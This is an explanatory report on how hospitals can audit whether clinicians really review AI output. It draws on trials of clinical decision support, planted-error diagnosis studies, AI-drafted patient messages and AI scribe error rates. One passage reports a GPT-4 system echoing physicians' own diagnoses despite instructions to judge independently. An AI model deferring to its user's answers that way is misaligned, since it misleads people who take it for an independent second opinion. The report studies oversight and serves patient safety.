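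For the comparison group, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and logging its warnings without showing them to anyone. This gave Penda a baseline for its main measure of how clinicians responded to warnings, the share of visits "left in red". A visit was left in red if the AI's last response on at least one part of it was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the software checks again and the colour will probably change.

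At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended in red both in the group whose clinicians could see the warnings and in the shadow group, whose clinicians couldn't. Without the shadow group, Penda might have taken the other 60-odd per cent of visits as evidence that clinicians were responding to the tool.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that responses often arrived too late because the system slowed down under load. They cut the average delay to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, when a warning could no longer change much, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

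In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic promoted the tool and coached others, managers tracked responses, and clinicians learned their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The share left in red fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. Because the technical repairs came shortly before this, the study can't show how much of the fall was due to coaching.

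Some clinicians were also not responding, which the average did not show. The rate fell to zero among the tenth of clinicians who left the fewest visits in red, but rose again towards the end of the study among those who left the most. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

A left-in-red rate measures how often visits are left with a red warning, not whether patients got the right care. A clinician can lower her rate by correcting a mistake, but also by following a wrong warning or adding words to the notes that clear it. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If the notes were accurate, leaving that visit in red was the right decision, but it would have counted against the clinician's ranking. Penda offered praise, whereas naviHealth reportedly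 threatened discipline, but a ranking based on agreement with the AI still rewards clinicians for agreeing with wrong outputs.

### What independent physicians found

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which visits came from the AI group or that the study concerned an AI tool. In the main period, from March, the AI group made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the history, 10 per cent fewer in choosing tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The reduction in treatment errors amounted to about seven fewer visits with an error in every hundred. In the first month, when clinicians were mostly leaving red warnings unresolved, treatment errors fell by only about 4 per cent, and the data were compatible with no effect.

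The physicians' ratings also show how reliable the colours were. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, grouped by the colour of the AI's last response on that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
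| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Worse colours went with more errors in history, diagnosis and treatment, but colour had almost no relation to errors in tests. The physicians found no treatment error in nearly a third of the visits whose treatment was left in red, so some of those clinicians may have been right to keep their treatment plans. A third of the visits with green for treatment contained a treatment error, so a clinic could reduce its left-in-red rate to zero and still have many patients on the wrong treatment.

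The physicians' ratings were an imperfect standard. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind largely averages out in a study comparing thousands of visits, but a clinic judging one clinician on twenty cases would need several raters for each case.

Korom and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, as cheaper alternatives to physician raters. Both models' ratings agreed with the physicians' at least as well as the physicians' agreed with one another. They also showed larger benefits from AI Consult, with treatment errors falling by 21.5 and 19.1 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest this may be because clinicians in the AI group had already revised their notes in response to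 a language model. An AI rater that favours the same kinds of notes as the tool will tend to approve notes the tool has influenced, so it can't serve as the independent judge in an audit of this kind.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyze and report the results, selected the physician raters, and advised on further development of the tool, which runs on its model. Seven of the paper's eighteen authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how far the company's interests could have affected the error counts, but there is still reason to want an independent test.

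### Two deaths with red warnings in the log

Penda's staff filed twelve patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the comparison group. Two concerned deaths, and in both cases AI Consult had produced several red warnings. Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the advice. But the records don't establish in either case that a clinician read the warnings and dismissed them.

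One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software generated warnings recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but never displayed them because the clinician was in the comparison group. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the tool recommended a fresh check of the breathing and oxygen treatment. This clinician was in the AI group, but the visit took place early in the first month, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

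An auditor who had only the AI's output and the final notes might classify both deaths as ignored warnings. In the infant's case, a clinician may have overridden correct advice, or the software may have failed to deliver it, and the two faults need different fixes. The log therefore has to record when each warning appeared on the screen and when the clinician acknowledged it, although an acknowledgement proves only that the clinician clicked.

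### A randomised trial without incentives

Many of the researchers behind the 2024 audit then ran a larger trial of the second version, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Nobody offered the officers extra incentives to follow the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. They also disclose that two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

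Six Kenyan family physicians assessed the decisions in 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds of their rating a decision as appropriate were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the comparison group.

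After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. WEMU reports this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment, 102 against 94. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A clinic would therefore need a very long time to learn from patient outcomes whether its reviewers were paying attention.

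The trial's evidence on how clinicians responded to warnings comes from 1,000 red warnings. The expert panel rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. A log that counted partial adherence as acceptance would record a 77 per cent acceptance rate, but the panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases.

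Most of these 716 unjustified responses must have been failures to make full use of good advice. Only 82 of the warnings were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses concerned advice that the panel had rated as safe. Clinicians ignored the advice altogether in only 232 responses, so in at least 484 of the unjustified ones they had followed it fully or in part, and a partial correction can leave the dangerous part of a plan in place.

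The opposite failure, obeying a bad warning, is much harder to measure from such records because there were only 42 bad warnings. An estimated catch rate near one half would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The AI group had 52 clinical officers, so there was less than one unsafe warning per officer, too few to estimate an individual's catch rate. At the same rate, a clinic would have to pay experts to read about 2,400 red warnings to find 100 unsafe ones.

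## Diagnosis trials that give physicians wrong AI advice

Penda's records contained too few bad warnings to show how any one clinician responds to them. Researchers can avoid this shortage by writing the wrong advice themselves. They then know which outputs are wrong and can show the same case to one physician with good advice and to another with bad advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of this kind in *Trust or Verify*. They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and NEJM AI published it in 2026. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Qazi and colleagues wanted to know whether bad advice would also mislead physicians trained in AI when they could choose whether to consult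 the AI.

### Three planted errors in six cases

The 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. A computer assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups. All had 75 minutes to diagnose the same six vignettes (written descriptions of a patient), in random order. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

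The control group had access to ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The protocol called for subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify. Such errors are hard to design in any planted-error test, because even a careless reviewer will catch an obvious error, and missing one that no doctor could detect from the case description isn't evidence of carelessness.

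For each vignette, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative. The other items appear to add up to 12 points, so the top diagnosis would make up 60 per cent of the score. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), gave it at most two points, roughly a tenth of the total. The heavier weight is reasonable because a wrong top diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, but it probably also increased the measured loss of accuracy.

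According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the control group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

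### What the 14 points measure

In records of live use, wrong AI outputs tend to come from difficult cases. A blurred scan can mislead both the tool and the radiologist, so a low catch rate may reflect hard cases rather than inattentive reviewers. Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same vignettes. A computer assigned the physicians to groups, so the groups could differ in skill, experience or trust in AI only by chance, which the confidence interval takes into account. The errors in the advice therefore explain the lower scores.

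However, no group in the trial worked without AI, so it only compares wrong advice with good advice. A physician might score 75 per cent alone and 90 per cent with good advice. If she recognises wrong advice and ignores it, she scores 75, and the trial records a loss of 15 points even though she did not follow the AI. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from following wrong advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given. To separate the two, researchers would need a third group without AI, or a record of each physician's diagnosis before she saw the advice.

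The average also understates the loss per wrong output, because only three of the six vignettes had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the vignettes with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the advice had no effect on the rest, the loss on the vignettes with errors was about 40 points among participants who consulted it.

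The groups may not have done equally well on the unaltered vignettes, though. A physician who spots an error in one recommendation may distrust a good one in the next, so some of the loss would come from cases where the AI was right. An auditor who runs a similar test should report the catch rate on the flawed cases separately from the false override rate on the others.

### Training as a safeguard

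Hospitals often respond to automation bias with a training course. The participants in the Pakistan trial had taken one that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and errors in the AI's advice still lowered their scores, so a training certificate can't replace a test of what reviewers do. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. A hospital could measure the effect of its own course by randomly choosing which staff take it first, then testing everyone on the same planted errors before the rest take it.

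A follow-up by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested adding cues about the AI's accuracy to the display. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. To set expectations, the researchers showed one group how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. That group also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. It scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

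The traffic light may have prompted physicians to look harder at the case. But a physician can also reject a recommendation just because the light is red, and she would miss any error that the other models failed to flag. A hospital that adopts such a display should also test physicians with planted errors that get a green light.

### From vignettes to a ward

Half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a tool in routine use. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. In 32 observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

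If a tool on a ward errs once in twenty cases and each error lowers the score by 28 points, the average score falls by 1.4 points, not the 14 it would fall if half the cases contained errors. But the loss per error may depend on how common errors are, because physicians who see a mistake in every other case have good reason to be warier than those who rarely see one. The trial could therefore overstate the total damage on a ward and still understate how likely a physician is to miss a given error. *Augmentation or erosion* similarly warns against applying figures from an experiment with simulated AI advice on mammograms directly to practice.

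A vignette also presents the relevant facts in a tidy form, and the physician can't examine the patient again, order a scan or ask a colleague. On a ward, any of these steps might expose a wrong diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

Ward conditions such as time pressure can make review worse, too. Participants in the vignette study had an average of twelve and a half minutes per vignette. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, half of them under time pressure. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

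Another difference is whether clinicians choose to consult the AI. Where its output appears automatically, as in the head-scan example, the share of reviewers exposed to an error rises from about 70 per cent towards 100. Where clinicians have to ask for it, they may do so mainly when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to recognise bad advice. A hospital therefore needs to plant errors in its own workflow to learn how often its clinicians catch them. The result from Pakistan supports running that test but cannot replace it.

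### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied when physicians should see the AI's opinion. They recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave them an hour to complete up to six vignettes. One group of 27 could read an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before answering. The other 43 answered first with conventional resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. The system also compared the physician's opinion with its own and listed criticisms of each diagnosis.

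Nobody planted errors in this trial. Two physicians who did not know the source of an answer marked it on a 19-point scale, with these average results:

| Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the group that later saw the AI's opinion. For AI alone, the abstract gives 90 per cent instead of 87. The three-point difference between the two workflows could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

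The AI alone outscored physicians working without it, so a physician who copied its answers would have done well on these vignettes. Deferring to the AI raises average accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, so average accuracy can't show that physicians review better when the AI goes first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a different study, in which physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it.

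The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, even though the model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering what the physician had written. Everett and colleagues compared 29 outputs from each workflow with physicians' answers to the same vignettes. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 cases (3 per cent) when it had not been given a physician's answer, and in 14 of 29 (48 per cent) when it had. The comparison covered only two vignettes, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

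When a model lists a physician's own diagnoses because she typed them in, its output is less valuable as a second opinion, and she may mistake it for independent confirmation. Hospitals that record a physician's first judgement should therefore give the AI only the details of the case, without that judgement.

### Counting changes of mind

If a reviewer records her judgement before seeing the AI's output, an auditor can compare that judgement with the AI's output and her final decision in every case. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 head scans this way, deciding whether each shows a bleed, and an independent panel establishes the right answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

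| First judgement | AI output | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 156 | 156 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The radiologist was right in 170 cases at first and in 179 at the end, so her accuracy rose from 85 to 89.5 per cent. She changed 15 wrong answers to right ones but also changed six right answers to wrong ones, and readers who saw only the two accuracy figures would not know about those six.

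The AI was wrong in 20 cases and the radiologist corrected eight, a catch rate of 40 per cent. She also rejected nine of the 180 correct outputs, a false override rate of 5 per cent. The auditor could calculate both rates without her first judgements, but needed them to see why she missed the other 12 errors. In six, she dropped a correct answer after seeing the AI output, which points to automation bias. In the other six, she had already made the same mistake as the AI. Telling her to be more sceptical of the AI might prevent some of the switches, but she would probably need help with reading scans to avoid the shared mistakes. The Penda audit had trouble separating these two problems when the AI approved errors that were already in the notes.

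Everett and colleagues counted changes in a similar way, using a four-point score for the final diagnosis and next steps. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Most drops were a single point, so not every drop was a change from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone and again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Some of the AI answers were wrong. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The AI was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, physicians abandoned a right answer even though the AI's answer was also right.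 An auditor should therefore check that the new answer matches the AI's before attributing the change to automation bias.

The time between the two answers also matters. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. In about 7 per cent of the AI-aided assessments, they replaced a correct estimate with an inaccurate one in line with faulty AI advice. Some of these changes might have happened without any AI, because people who estimate a percentage twice often give two different numbers. Recording the first judgement just before the AI output appears reduces this problem. Asking reviewers to repeat a few cases without AI would measure how much their answers vary anyway.

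### Reliance when the reviewer and the AI disagree

Switch counts depend on how often the reviewer and the AI disagree, so two reviewers with the same habits can have different totals. Chanda and colleagues therefore calculated two rates, both of which would ideally be close to 100 per cent. Physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64.3 per cent of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6 per cent of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. For the radiologist in the example, the rates are 15 out of 24 (62.5 per cent) and 8 out of 14 (57 per cent).

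Physicians who had the right answer kept it despite wrong AI advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The citations may have persuaded them, or physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its citations more favorably. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because supporting citations were not randomly assigned. An auditor could still use the finding by planting some errors with plausible references.

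Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, can be a larger problem than over-reliance. In *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined simulations with data from more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images before seeing the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, participants kept a right answer about five times as often as they gave it up. When the advice was right, they kept a wrong answer about twice as often as they corrected it. Writing down an answer may make people reluctant to change it, so recording a first judgement might reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

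Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single Appropriate Reliance score. Write each case as three digits for the first judgement, the AI output and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score is then:

AR = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / all cases

N011, for example, is the number of cases in which the reviewer was wrong, the AI was right and she changed her mind. The arrows mean that when she and the AI were both wrong, a case counts only if her confidence fell, and when both were right, only if it rose. The pooled score was 0.28, which is "poor" on the proposed scale.

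This score is hard to use in a hospital. Suppose the radiologist in the example had resolved all 38 disagreements correctly, but her confidence had not changed in any of the other cases. She would have scored 38 out of 200, or 0.19, which counts as "insufficient" on the scale. If she was already certain of her correct readings, her confidence could not have risen. The two rates for disagreements are easier to interpret, and the hospital can calculate them without asking anyone about confidence.

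### The cost of a first answer, and tokens

Having physicians answer before the AI does can add time to each case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference compatible with chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap widened to 92 seconds. At that rate, a physician with 40 cases in a shift would need about an extra hour. Having the physician answer first in only a random one in twenty cases would cut this to about three minutes. A yes-or-no judgement on a scan should also take less time than a written diagnosis with arguments.

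Asking for a first judgement in sampled cases changes the work that the auditor wants to observe. A radiologist who normally looks at the AI's outline first will read the scan herself when the software requires her judgement before showing the outline. She may therefore review those cases better than she usually does. Planting errors in some cases without asking for a first judgement would show whether she catches fewer of them when nothing prompts her to think first.

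Some reviewers will also enter a token answer just to unlock the AI output. In the Everett trial, all six participants who departed from the instructions were in the group that had to answer first, and some of them pasted in the vignette without their own responses. This happened in a paid session with a facilitator present, so it is likely to be more common on a busy night shift.

Token answers distort the counts. If a radiologist enters "no bleed" every time, she will often be right, because most head scans show none. When the tool misses a bleed and she accepts its output, she appears in the record to have made the same mistake independently, although she never looked at the scan. With open questions, a careless first diagnosis will usually be wrong, and a physician who starts with a wrong answer cannot change from right to wrong, however readily she follows the AI.

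The software should hide the AI output until the reviewer submits her first answer, and log how long she had the case open. An auditor can look for answers that arrive within seconds or hardly vary from case to case. The auditor can also compare her first answers with decisions she makes on similar cases when the AI is unavailable. If the first answers are much less accurate, she probably entered them without real effort, and the auditor should treat counts of how often she switched her answer after seeing the AI output as unreliable.

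## AI-drafted messages and notes: testing whether sign-off means reading

Clinicians also sign AI-drafted text, such as replies to patients and consultation notes. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well primary care physicians catch errors in drafted replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

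PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would correct the errors in four AI-generated drafts. On average, the physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each faulty draft, at least four physicians edited it but left the error in. An edit log would show that those four had worked on the draft, even though they missed the error.

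Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 said the drafts were safe to use. Only one of the 20 had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply with an error in it.

With 20 participants, these figures are rough. If 13 miss an error, the true share could be anywhere from about 41 to 85 per cent. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation had no comparison group, unlike the randomised trial in Pakistan. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis without AI too. The patients were also fictitious, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual. But Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance fell because most of the drafts were fine, so it might fall further in routine use, where a hospital would hope for far fewer errors than four in 18.

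### Why drafted text is hard to check

A physician can spot a misspelled medicine by reading the draft, but to catch outdated vaccine advice she also has to know the current advice. The clot and ketoacidosis errors are harder to catch because nothing in a friendly paragraph about stomach viruses looks wrong. She has to go back to the patient's message, work out what a good reply would contain, and notice that the draft lacks it.

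A proposed diagnosis is usually one claim, which a physician can weigh against the findings, but a consultation note makes dozens. A reader who finds the first twenty correct has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Fluent prose can also change the emphasis. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) warns that software may turn a tentative discussion into a definite action, or confuse what the clinician considered with what she and the patient agreed. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a clinician who says "possibly" to patients reports that the AI writes the diagnosis as definitive. The altered sentence is shorter and reads better than the accurate one, and a colleague who later relies on the note can't tell that "possibly" is missing.

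Checking an AI draft thoroughly can use up the time it was meant to save. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. In live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, few clinicians used the drafts, and almost all drafts needed edits before sending.

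### What a reviewer of a discharge summary cannot see

A physician answering a message can at least read the patient's own words. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* considers a harder case, a newborn's discharge from hospital, where the record may lack some of what the reviewer needs to know. The study defines oversight asymmetry as a situation in which a practitioner is responsible for verifying and correcting an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it effectively.

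The researchers searched 16 Reddit communities and kept 64 threads, containing 2,848 comments. They did not observe any discharges or examine discharge documents. They had hoped to study AI-assisted discharge documents for newborns, but almost no threads discussed such documents, so they widened the question before they began coding. They then analysed conversations about discharge separately from seven threads about AI in documentation and communication, and asked what the two sets would imply together.

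In one discharge thread, a parent described nurses persuading a physician to keep a baby's feeding tube in for another day. The researchers think this decision was based on what the nurses saw at the bedside. In an AI thread, a clinician had received a well-written AI summary of a patient's hospital stay. The summary listed the medicines the hospital had started, but left out why the hospital had chosen the dose of an anticonvulsant, whether the patient had had a seizure, and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

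Someone checking an AI-drafted summary for a newborn can see the draft and, if the software links each statement to its source, the notes behind it, but not what the nurses observed and never wrote down, or whether the parents have learned to feed the baby. Checking those points would mean finding the nurses and the parents and asking them. Several clinicians in the AI threads valued source links, but the links can't show reasons that nobody recorded.

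In one nurse's account, nurses and physicians considered a discharge unsafe and every nurse declined to sign it, so the nurse manager completed the paperwork and the discharge went ahead. The study concludes that a nominal human checkpoint can remain in place when nobody can exercise real oversight. It recommends that hospitals measure the time and correction work that review takes before they count the hours saved by AI as capacity for more patients.

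The study can't show how often this happens, because nobody verified who the contributors were and the findings about checking AI text come mainly from four threads. In one of those threads, a clinician gave a counterexample. This clinician always read the AI's summary, checked the consultation details and added what was missing, and estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent.

### Error rates in AI scribes

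AI scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to condense the transcript into a draft note, which the clinician edits and signs. Preston and colleagues point out that the clinician may be unable to check the note during the visit, so she has to compare it with her memory of the conversation, perhaps after several similar ones.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where a Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". The clinic also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had described a history of cancer. The first error is obvious and nobody would act on it, but another doctor could easily take the second for a real instruction.

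*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18 per cent of these, invented content in 11.5 per cent, and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 per cent. Nineteen drafts (5.3 per cent) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

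The physicians rated notes of their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, without the recordings. They could not report omissions of details they had themselves forgotten, so the true omission rate could well be higher than 18 per cent.

Studies with an independent reference avoid this problem. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared a scribe that used both video and sound with a human-written record of simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, recording 36 incorrectly and omitting ten. It recorded one prawn allergy as no known allergies, which looks like a routine entry. RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports on a comparison by the US Veterans Health Administration, which gave 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians audio of the same standardised visits. The scribes'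 notes were consistently worse.

A low error rate per sentence can still leave errors in many notes. *For the record*, a review of the field (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), cites invented content in 1.47 per cent of note sentences and omissions of 3.45 per cent of transcript sentences. If these errors occur independently, a 30-sentence note has a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one invented sentence. The review also cites evidence that 44 per cent of invented sentences could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7 per cent of omissions.

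Human review can remove many errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Reviewers may catch fewer errors in summaries, because a missing symptom is harder to notice than the wrong words typical of speech recognition. Careful editing also took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations, which would add up to an hour and a half over 20 visits.

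### How much editing reveals

Once a scribe is in use, the easiest thing to measure is how much clinicians change. Software compares the draft with the signed note and counts the word edits, a measure known as edit distance. The vendor in the Davis pilot reported how much of each draft clinicians retained, which gives:

share changed = (words added + words substituted + words deleted) / words in the final note

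The median was 9 per cent, and physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9 per cent) unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent.

Reading these figures as a scale from careless to careful can be misleading, as three invented notes illustrate. Each is 300 words long when signed. In the second and third, the patient has said that she stopped taking apixaban, a blood thinner, a week ago, but the draft reads "continues apixaban".

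| Note | Word edits | Share changed | Time open | Serious error in draft | Serious error in signed note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 80 seconds | None | None |
| 2 | 90 | 30% | 6 minutes | "continues apixaban" | Still there |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3% | 90 seconds | "continues apixaban" | Corrected |

The first physician read an accurate draft and had nothing to change. The second rewrote the history in her own style and added details for billing, but missed the error about apixaban. The third changed "continues" to "stopped". The second physician looks the most careful if judged by the amount of editing, but only her patient's record now contains a dangerous mistake.

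In the Davis data, the ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34 per cent of the words in their 21 notes with editing data. In the interviews by Guo and colleagues, 26 of 30 clinicians described edits that made notes more professional or quicker to read, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons. Only 17 described correcting factual, transcription or attribution errors. These figures count the clinicians who raised each topic, so they don't measure how common each kind of edit is. They do show that a heavily edited note may have had few errors in the draft.

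Sorting edits by content helps a little. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes and divided the changes into 713 units. Tests and procedures appeared in 40 per cent of the units, medicines in 27 per cent and the certainty of a statement in 4 per cent. A hospital could track changes to medicines and doses separately, so that stylistic edits don't obscure them. But the researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the final notes were correct, so the 4 per cent could mean either that AI scribes seldom overstate a diagnosis or that clinicians seldom notice when they do.

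An auditor can learn almost nothing from a single unedited note, but more from editing data over many notes. If a physician signs 200 notes in a row without an edit, and the tool makes serious errors as often as the Davis scribe did, about 11 of those notes should contain a serious error. The chance that none did is less than one in 10,000, so she has almost certainly signed serious errors, although the auditor can't tell from the log which notes contain them.

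Trends in editing are harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes for early signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. But clinicians may also edit less because the vendor has improved the model or because they have adapted to it. Guo and colleagues interviewed some clinicians who had started saying examination findings aloud so that the scribe would record them.

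### How long the draft was open

An auditor can set a minimum reading time for notes, as for insurance claims. For a 300-word note, it is about 75 seconds. The software should record the total time the draft was on the clinician's screen. It should also log how long after the visit she signed, because a clinician who checks a note at the end of the day is relying on an older memory.

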